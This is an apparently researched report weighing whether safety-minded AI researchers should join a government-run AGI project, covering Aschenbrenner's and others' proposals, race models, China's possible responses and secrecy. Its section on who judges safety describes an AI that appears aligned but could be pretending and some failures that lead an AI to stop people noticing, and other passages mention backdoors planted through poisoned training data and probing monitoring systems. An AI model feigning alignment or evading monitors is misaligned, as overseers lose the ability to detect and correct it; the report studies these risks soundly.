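# Whether safety-minded AI researchers should join a government-run AGI project

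## What a government-run AGI project would be and who is asked to join

A government-run AGI project is a state-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The state may employ the staff itself or control contractors or merged companies. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now lead the effort to build AGI. Since 2024, several American writers and one official commission have proposed or predicted a project in which the US government builds AGI itself or takes charge of the companies building it. Such a project would need people who can judge whether a very capable AI system is safe to run. Many people with that skill chose their careers because they fear a catastrophe from AI, and they disagree about whether to join.

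### The people in question

Safety-minded AI researchers mainly work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or society intend. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human at nearly all cognitive work, because people could no longer check such a system's work by doing it themselves.

In this report, a safety-minded researcher is one who chooses jobs mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The term describes a motive, so it does not quite match job titles. Frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models of their time) have safety teams that work to find and reduce the dangers of the company's own systems. Some members of those teams would do the work for the pay or the intellectual interest, and some safety-minded people work on computer security or policy instead.

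People with this motive can still disagree about where to work. The journalist Spencer Ackerman gives an example from September 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but he kept working there. Ackerman considers that nihilism, but one would also expect it from someone who thinks safety work has to happen where the dangerous systems are.

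### Degrees of state control

The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, describes nationalisation as a series of stages through which a government gains control of privately owned companies, with outright seizure as a last resort in a crisis. The first three rows of the table follow those stages. The last two divide the greatest degree of government control into the forms that matter most to a potential recruit.

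| Degree of control | What the state does | Who employs the researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Requires reports on models, computing clusters and incidents; evaluates models; sets security rules | An AI company |
| Conditional permission | Gains access to the most advanced training runs; restricts who may use certain models and whether a company may release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | An AI company |
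| Operational integration | Sets up classified development work; directs computing capacity; gives companies priority for chips and power | An AI company, with a security clearance |
| Merged consortium | Brings several companies into one effort under its direction | A joint venture or contractor |
| State laboratory | Owns the effort and runs it | The state |

The first three rows are forms of soft nationalisation, in which the state controls private developers through contracts, security rules, licences or shareholdings without fully owning them. Visibility and permission alone do not make a government-run AGI project, because the companies still decide what to build. Operational integration becomes a government-run AGI project when officials direct the classified work towards AGI, a change that outsiders might find hard to see.

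Centralisation, the merging of several AGI efforts into one, is different from state control. A state could open its own laboratory alongside the private ones, which would add a competitor, and companies could merge without the state taking charge. Most of the American proposals combine centralisation with state control, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

Some of these steps are legally much easier than others. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that expropriation or nationalisation would need Congress, while the executive branch can change export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without it. This is one reason to expect government involvement to grow gradually, through the steps in the upper rows of the table, with no single day when a researcher is invited to join.

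### The proposals

The best-known account of a government-run AGI project is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate and speed up AI research, would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

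The project in this forecast would resemble a defence contractor more than a government laboratory. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the companies would merge "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a facility for classified information and less freedom to leave. In return, the country would get protection against Chinese espionage, a chain of command that does not end with a company's chief executive, and perhaps room to use some of its lead for safety work.

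Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, that the project will happen whether or not it is good. Other writers dispute that it is inevitable. He also argues for the project in the chapter, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start is better than a later one. He closes by appealing to the researchers who "get the call", for whom it will be "our duty to serve the free world". Yet he admits he has no confidence that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently. He calls its competence perhaps the most important open variable, and it matters greatly to anyone deciding whether to join.

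Five months later the idea had official backing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, made it the first of ten key recommendations in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve. Congress, they wrote, should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The commission asked for two specific actions:

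- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them.
- The secretary of defense would give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers fill first.

Neither action concerns safety. The commission's definition of AGI is also more demanding than usual because it includes surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Despite the name, the members do not seem to have had in mind a new government laboratory like Los Alamos. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the design to the executive branch.

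Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI tried to fill in the details of that design in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including AI researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Well before nationalising frontier AI research was a fashionable idea, at least one researcher had asked the pair to recommend it, taking Jeremie Harris aside during a tour of an AI company for an earlier investigation.

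Harris and Harris consider options ranging from arm's-length incentives through contracts to nationalisation. They expect a public-private partnership, and think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner if a single department has to oversee it. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the state could run such a project well from day to day. Officials would therefore supervise at a high level, paying close attention to security, control of the AI systems, and the chain of command.

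The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, so private investors would keep paying for the growth in capabilities and would receive some of the returns. The government would pay directly for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. In this version of the project, a safety-minded researcher would probably work on the publicly funded part, alongside a much larger part that investors finance for profit.

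Harris and Harris want the project to keep the option of not building superintelligence if control looks unlikely, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission proposes. But they also hold that any version of the project would need offensive operations against rival programmes, above all China's, from the first day. Under their plan, someone who joined to work on alignment would also be joining a project that carries out those operations.

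In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recommend the Apollo programme as a model instead of the Manhattan Project. Each cost roughly 0.4% of US economic output a year, or $100 billion today. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build a single weapon, while civilians ran Apollo in public and its technology spread widely. An Apollo-style AGI programme would pay for safety and security research, technical approaches that companies neglect, energy supply, education and useful civilian applications. It would also use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China.

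An Apollo programme would be more comfortable for a safety researcher than a Manhattan Project because it would be more open, but the reasoning behind it is not especially cautious. Chessen and Martell want safety research partly because accidents would reduce public trust in AI and slow its adoption, and they want the United States to dominate the field. Someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI soon would object to both kinds of project for much the same reason.

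### Where matters stand in December 2026

The US government has announced no project to build AGI. Outsiders can't entirely rule out a secret one, and Aschenbrenner points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But a merger of the leading companies would be hard to hide, and none has happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's check of his forecasts as of 21 May 2026, found that most of the technical forecasts examined were holding up but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the forecast could still come true.

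Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the remark as an example of how nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray. Wright's department went on to build something different, the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 research projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

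In *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the Department of Energy describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, along with a consortium of national laboratories, companies and universities and an initiative on open models. The stated purposes are energy, basic science and national security, but not AGI, and companies take part as partners without merging. A researcher who took a Genesis job today would mostly be applying AI to science, which raises few of the questions that an AGI project would. The mission could still matter later because it gives the department practice in large-scale AI. Harris and Harris named the department as the most likely owner of a superintelligence project, but thought it had limited experience with the relevant kind of computer.

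State control of private AI companies has increased. The Cairo Review judged in June 2026 that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" but that soft nationalisation was already under way. An executive order that month rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new models before release. The same analysis calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize a laboratory because it has so many other means of influence, and that a seizure might drive away the best researchers. If that is right, even a state with far more power than Washington to compel companies is constrained by whether researchers are willing to stay.

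Calls for public ownership grew louder during 2026, and the motives behind them differ from those of 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer attacks that proposal, and every other form of state ownership, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). President Trump was also open to a public share in the companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Ackerman went furthest, explaining in a second article, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the goal was to expropriate the owners, not rescue them. The supporters of public ownership mainly want to take power or profit away from a few rich people. That aim doesn't settle whether the state should then build AGI faster, more slowly or not at all. Sanders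 at least has taken a position on this. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The choice

If a project began, a safety-minded researcher could join it, stay at an AI company outside it, or work at an independent institution, meaning a university, non-profit or evaluator that studies or tests AI and that the developer does not control. They could also oppose the project, either publicly or by persuading colleagues not to join.

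If the companies merge as Aschenbrenner expects, their staff will become part of the project without having applied, and will have to decide whether to leave. A researcher at a non-profit can usually move to a government post later, but the restrictions Aschenbrenner describes would make the opposite move difficult.

The decision depends on three questions, and people who argue about it often answer only one of them:

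- Is the project better than the alternative? The alternative might be a race between companies, a differently designed state project, or a world in which nobody builds AGI for some time, and the answer can change with the comparison.
- What would one person change in it? This asks for the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if that person joins and what would have happened otherwise, including who would have taken the post instead.
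- What is lost elsewhere? Every recruit leaves other work undone or to somebody else.

Whether a researcher should join depends on the difference they would make as well as on how good the project is. They might add little to a good project and be badly missed elsewhere. If a bad project will go ahead regardless, the relevant comparison is between the project with the researcher and the project without them, though a recruit whose presence helps to start the project or makes it look respectable has to count that too. Hiring researchers away from other organisations can also harm the project itself. Harris and Harris expect it to rely on universities and on outside organisations that specialise in auditing, evaluating and controlling AI, and it would also be hiring from them.

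## Whether a state project would race less than companies do

Much of the safety case for a government-run project rests on the hope that it would race less than companies do. Racing means cutting safety work or skipping a delay to reach a capability before a rival. Companies have reasons to race because they can lose customers, investors and staff if they fall behind. A state project could remove those reasons within one country, but it could also give other countries new reasons to race against it.

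### How one project could buy time

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that competition could push all the companies to race through the intelligence explosion, and expects at least some of them to neglect safety. A careful company could stop to investigate a warning sign, but unless its nearest rival stopped too, it would lose its lead and a careless company would soon be ahead. Companies could agree to slow down together, but they would have to negotiate the agreement and trust each other to keep it, whereas a single project could decide to wait on its own.

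A merger might also lengthen the lead over foreign rivals. Aschenbrenner wants to gather the best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). He thinks a private company probably can't stop a determined state from stealing its trained model, and a lead doesn't help much if a rival can copy the model. A secure project with a clear lead could, for example, delay a training run by three months because some measurements of alignment look ambiguous. He doubts that regulation could achieve the same thing, because he expects the situation to change every week.

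Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that building AGI faster could mean racing less. If pooled chips brought the American project to human-level AI sooner, and China's progress didn't change, the project would have more time to pause before superintelligence. They think safety work would be particularly valuable in that period.

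Having fewer developers could help even if none of them became more careful, because every project that can build a dangerous system is another chance for somebody to make a mistake or misuse it. If five projects each ran an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 23%. Merging them would lower the risk as long as the merged project's own risk was below 23%. The argument that governments would be more patient than companies because they don't depend on next year's revenue seems weaker. Elections and military rivals put governments under time pressure too, and Aschenbrenner himself compares managing the intelligence explosion to fighting a war.

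A different argument for a single project is that it would be easier to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that officials who wanted to slow or halt American AI development would have fewer developers to coordinate. If the project's leaders concluded that their strategy was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Much of the preparation, including export controls, security for model weights and research into what other countries can do, would be useful for either building AGI or halting its development. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence soon might see this as the best reason to join.

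Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, still think a national project would be too dangerous. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as equally high under a national project and under today's light regulation. They rate the project as safer only on misuse by criminals and terrorists, and as more dangerous on war and lasting authoritarian rule. They also note that switching to enforcing a halt might require the people in charge to give up power.

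### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that helps to show when a merger would make a race safer. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

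A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by *D*. The runner-up can let the leader win, which gives it an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − *D*. It will hold back as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which works out as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore be this safe and no safer:

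- Safety level = min(1, *D*/*e*)
- Chance of disaster = 1 − min(1, *D*/*e*)

The table applies the formula to an imaginary merger that triples the lead. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure either quantity.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the merger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After the merger, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
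| After the merger, triple the enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After the merger, four times the enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

If enmity stays the same, the merger makes the race completely safe. But if enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the leader is less careful than before, even though its lead has tripled. Unless the race is already completely safe, a merger helps only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

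The number of teams also matters. Armstrong and his co-authors give a formula for the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster is 83% for five teams and 67% for two. Halving the enmity between five teams also lowers it to 67%, so in this case better relations reduce the risk about as much as removing three teams. The paper recommends both merging teams and building trust between them, but a national project might merge teams while weakening trust between those that remain.

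Enmity in the model measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster, so it falls when people become more afraid of disaster, even if they dislike their rivals as much as before. The runner-up's attitude matters most, because the leader can only be as careful as the runner-up allows. If the United States were ahead, convincing Chinese officials that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone might do more to make the American project safe than convincing the project's own managers.

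The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but if enmity differs between rivals, merging American companies may not make the leader any safer. Suppose the leading company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese project, with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival would allow it a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese project would allow only 0.375. Merging with the American rival would not raise the leader's safety level unless it also increased the lead over China or improved relations. If China weren't racing, the American rival would limit the leader's caution, and a merger would remove that limit. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if China isn't racing yet, but that is also when provoking China would do the most damage.

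Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, the highest enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone's capabilities are known, but 50% if no team knows even its own. A runner-up that knows it is close behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. A state project would probably learn more about its rivals than a company can, because it could draw on intelligence agencies. Barnett and Scher think such a project would need an accurate measure of the American lead. But hiding capabilities isn't a simple remedy, because secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

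### How China might respond

Many American arguments for a national project assume that China is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Even the United States has been inconsistent, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also warn that talk of a race could push China into one. However, China's public behaviour is limited evidence, because a state trying to reach superintelligence first would have reasons to hide it.

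A centralised American project would send China a much stronger signal than talk would. Forethought suggests that China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so more efficiently, in which case the American lead would stay the same or shrink. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. China might try to slow it too, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Better security would make the project's model weights harder to steal, but China would put more effort into stealing them. Barnett and Scher think light regulation has an advantage here, because companies that keep improving their products look like business as usual.

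The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these assumptions count against racing, because a rival government would see an American project as a threat to its survival. The rival would keep up if it could steal the project's research, and if it couldn't, it might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

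Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma:

- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The project might hide its progress, but its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal.
- The rival might think it could still win, but that would require a very close race, with none of the spare time that the project was supposed to provide for safety.

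The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead that gives a project time to be cautious would also make a rival desperate.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already have the means to stop each other's AI projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state could start by spying on a rival's project, then use insiders or hackers to covertly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power or cooling, and eventually fire missiles at the data centres themselves. A "Manhattan Project" in the desert would be easy to find by satellite, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

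The project could try to protect itself from attack by putting its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars. The delay would use up much of the time that the merger was supposed to save. Being careful wouldn't make the project safe from attack either, because rivals would fear for their survival whether or not it kept control of a superintelligence. A long pause for safety work would give them more time to act.

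The threat of sabotage might slow everyone down, though, and the three authors hope it would postpone superintelligence. That would give safety researchers more time without anyone having to merge or join a government project. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that deterrence would probably slow progress without stopping it for good, and could lead to military escalation. If data centres became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left.

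An attack is less certain than these arguments imply. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. That is also when Aschenbrenner's project would want to slow down and work on alignment.

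If racing is so dangerous for both countries, both might prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman describe the countries' choice as a trust dilemma and give illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough confidence to hold back.

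The conclusion depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a country would do better to hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that the other would too. If it were above 10, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, as in the more familiar prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a national project tend to think that winning alone would be very valuable, while Katzke and Futerman think that a country that won would probably face war, lose control of the AI or lose its democracy.

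They also give an example in which a rational US government would race. The government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to human survival. It would decide differently if it became confident that China was less than 10% likely to build superintelligence. Checking what China is doing could therefore make the United States more cautious even if nobody became more worried about AI.

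*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier models by allowing a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. In the model, each country either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause for purely selfish reasons. If they worry less about it and are evenly matched, both race. Under some conditions in between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

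Their model also has a fourth outcome, in which the country in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. This is a serious problem for the plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down, because a pause that seems safe could give the rival a reason to hurry. A larger lead makes the rival less likely to succeed, but the project would still need to know how large its lead was and how its rival saw the risks.

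### Whether the project would spend its lead

In Armstrong's model, the leading team uses as much of its lead as it can on safety. The people running a real project might instead use the lead to increase their military advantage or to make sure they finish first. Forethought worries that if the United States created the project to beat China, pausing at the crucial time could become politically harder, even with a larger lead. The US-China commission's proposal would have this problem from the start, because racing is its stated purpose.

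In Aschenbrenner's example of a three-month delay, the project's leaders also receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. He doesn't say what they should do. A safety researcher might have good evidence that the next system was dangerous and still lose the argument, because officials would be weighing that evidence against a threat the researcher couldn't assess.

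The values of the government in power matter too. Rendall and his co-authors point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States would treat an international safety regime as an important goal. They argue that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A later administration might care more, but researchers who join a state project can't choose who will be in power when the most important decisions are made.

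Rivalry could also lead officials to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Most AI companies couldn't meet Compton's standard either, so this is a reason to fear any race. But a state has more to lose if a foreign rival wins than a company does if a competitor wins.

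Even leaders who wanted to use the lead for safety work might find it too short. Barnett and Scher think some of the main safety problems might take years or decades to solve, in which case a lead of a few months would be enough for only the easiest ones. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop ways to control it.

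Aschenbrenner answers that the project could put extra work into alignment during the intelligence explosion. AI systems might then be doing research much faster than people can, so a few months could be worth years of ordinary work. This could be true for problems where people can easily check the answer. It is less reassuring for alignment, because researchers would rely on AI systems to help decide whether those same systems were trustworthy.

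Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, rejects the idea of buying time in this way. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) responded to the commission's proposal by writing that "an AGI race is a suicide race", because nobody has a reliable way to control such a system and competition would leave no opportunity to find one. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, healthcare and defence instead. He presents this view of the dangers as a scientific consensus, but Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided on how hard a superintelligence would be to control. If Tegmark is right, a longer lead is of little use. However, his argument applies just as much to companies trying to build AGI, so it doesn't favour leaving the work to them.

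A merger could also remove some existing pressures towards safety. Forethought notes that companies have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. It isn't clear how strong these incentives would be as companies approached AGI, but a single project wouldn't have them, and its internal teams might still compete to be first.

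Comparing a well-run state project with completely unregulated companies is also misleading. Hadshar and Davidson think that governments could feasibly use regulation to prevent many of the bad effects of domestic racing without merging the companies. Aschenbrenner disagrees because he thinks regulators would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. If he is right about the speed, the case for a merger is much stronger, but a new government project would have to make the same decisions in the same few months.

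Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they also expect it to intensify the race with China. This judgement is tentative, from what they call a rough research note, and no historical case is similar enough to settle the question. Still, reducing the number of American competitors doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make a race safer.

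Whether a state project races could depend heavily on its design. Barnett and Scher suggest that cautious leaders, civilian advisers and public input might make it less likely to race. They also think aiming for one specific strategic capability could be much safer than building superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept safety commitments. If they believed the promise, the offer could reduce hostility while the merger increased the lead.

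Other parts of the American plans would make such a promise hard to believe. Chinese officials would notice the offensive operations that Harris and Harris propose long before they could tell whether the Americans were willing to stop.

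## How secrecy and concentrated power would affect safety work

Extra time for safety work is only useful if the people in charge learn about problems and act on them. A government-run project would probably keep much of its work secret. If it also replaced the private developers, nobody else in the country would have a comparable AI system to test its claims against. Secrecy and concentrated power could both make it harder for a researcher inside the project to be heard. But supporters think safety is impossible without the secrecy, and that an elected government should hold this power instead of company executives.

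### The case for secrecy

Anyone who copies a model's weights, whether a terrorist group or a rival state, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that every other safety measure therefore depends on security. Theft would also erase the project's lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none.

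Spies would want researchers' ideas as well as the model weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. To protect such ideas, a project would have to restrict what its researchers discuss as well as secure its computers. A former Mossad cyber operative also warned Harris and Harris that China or Russia might tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor in an American superintelligence. If that happened, even a good safety team could deliver a system that a foreign government controlled.

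Aschenbrenner's doubt that companies could keep out a determined state has some support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that doing so may be impossible without government help. RAND's highest security level requires hardware that nobody had built when its report came out, and even that might not be enough. An Apollo Research staff member notes in *Implications of the AI Security Gap* that some of the experts RAND surveyed thought a much lower level would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best ones.

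However, the state could help with security without running the project. Forethought suggests that the state could protect several developers or require them to protect themselves. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one of its authors guessed that the US government could bring two to five projects up to RAND's second-highest security level, and perhaps the highest.

Some readers replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One gave a made-up example in which a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project, and splitting the effort between three projects lowers it to 33% for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is still about 70%. The thief's chance against each project would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. These figures assume that the three attempts are independent and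 that a national project wouldn't attract more determined thieves. The need for security is a strong argument for close government involvement, but a weaker one for merging all the developers.

### Working under state security

Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes vetting, monitoring and work in classified facilities. Researchers would also take regular integrity tests and know only the part of the research that their job required, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The government could also threaten to imprison anyone who leaked. Harris and Harris add close questioning about family and travel, monitoring of communications, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They would prefer a new site far from any city, where eavesdropping is harder. They accept that this would put some people off, but suspect that many of the best would come anyway because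 they see the work as a calling.

Others might want to join but fail the vetting. A senior researcher at a leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers came from abroad. Harris and Harris want to expand a programme that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners, but such access can disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its newest models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A foreign safety researcher who accepted all the restrictions of a state project could still lose access to the systems they had come to study.

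The Apollo staff member expects strict security to slow all AI research, and possibly safety research most. Much of the promising safety work involves experiments on the most powerful model available, such as looking for holes in the system that monitors it. Wide access to that model is a security risk, so researchers would have to wait for approval before many experiments. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might be especially difficult because its data could reveal too much about the weights. Researchers would also discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown, but describes it as a minimal sacrifice for protecting a technology this dangerous.

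Dividing up the research could also hide warning signs. If two teams each saw a model behave oddly, they might not learn that they had seen the same thing. Still, researchers inside the project would have much better access to models than those outside. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from July 2026, warns that the gap in access between company employees and outside safety researchers could widen even without a state project. Researchers whose work needs the strongest models may be better off working slowly inside the project than being unable to do that work at all.

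### Who would judge whether the AI was safe

Secrecy would also limit who takes part in decisions, which may matter more than slower research. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains how this could lead to disaster. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He describes a company that tells only a few officials about its project, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a state-run project.

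He predicts that whoever builds AGI first will hide it for some months, because the leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. He expects them to use the system during that time to automate their research and build stronger ones. Because so few people will know, only a few dozen will be responsible for making the latest AI systems trustworthy and for judging whether they have succeeded.

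A similarly small group of company leaders and members of the executive branch will read their reports and decide which warnings count. Kokotajlo gives the example of a system that seems well behaved but could be pretending. Retraining it differently would probably let people monitor its high-level thoughts, but would take time and money and produce a less powerful system. The group could easily decide that everything was probably fine.

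The president would lack the technical knowledge to assess the safety case (the developer's argument that its system is safe). Outside experts could assess it and might correct the developer's mistakes, but each additional expert is another person who could leak, so the president would have a reason not to invite many.

A researcher who saw the group make a serious mistake could go public. But Kokotajlo thinks that even company leaders who wanted power for themselves would tell the president about the AI, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut the project down. He thinks a president who already knew, and had agreed to keep the technology from China, would see the whistleblower as a traitor instead. He doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

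He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that the small group wrongly believes is aligned. People could notice and fix many alignment failures, but some would lead the AI to stop anyone from noticing. A single failure of that kind could be catastrophic once a very capable system had wide permissions.

This is a forecast, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in it. The best-supported part is that few people will see the evidence, because advocates of state security want this too. Harris and Harris write that security requires the group in control to stay small. The claim that a small group would judge badly is less certain, since a few able and cautious people might make better decisions than a large public debate would produce. A safety researcher who was one of a few dozen could have unusual influence over the technical findings, but would have nobody else to take them to if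 the leaders rejected them.

### Keeping the weights secret but not the risks

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected it to start a race that the least careful developer might win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public does, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project. He used to assume it was enough for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

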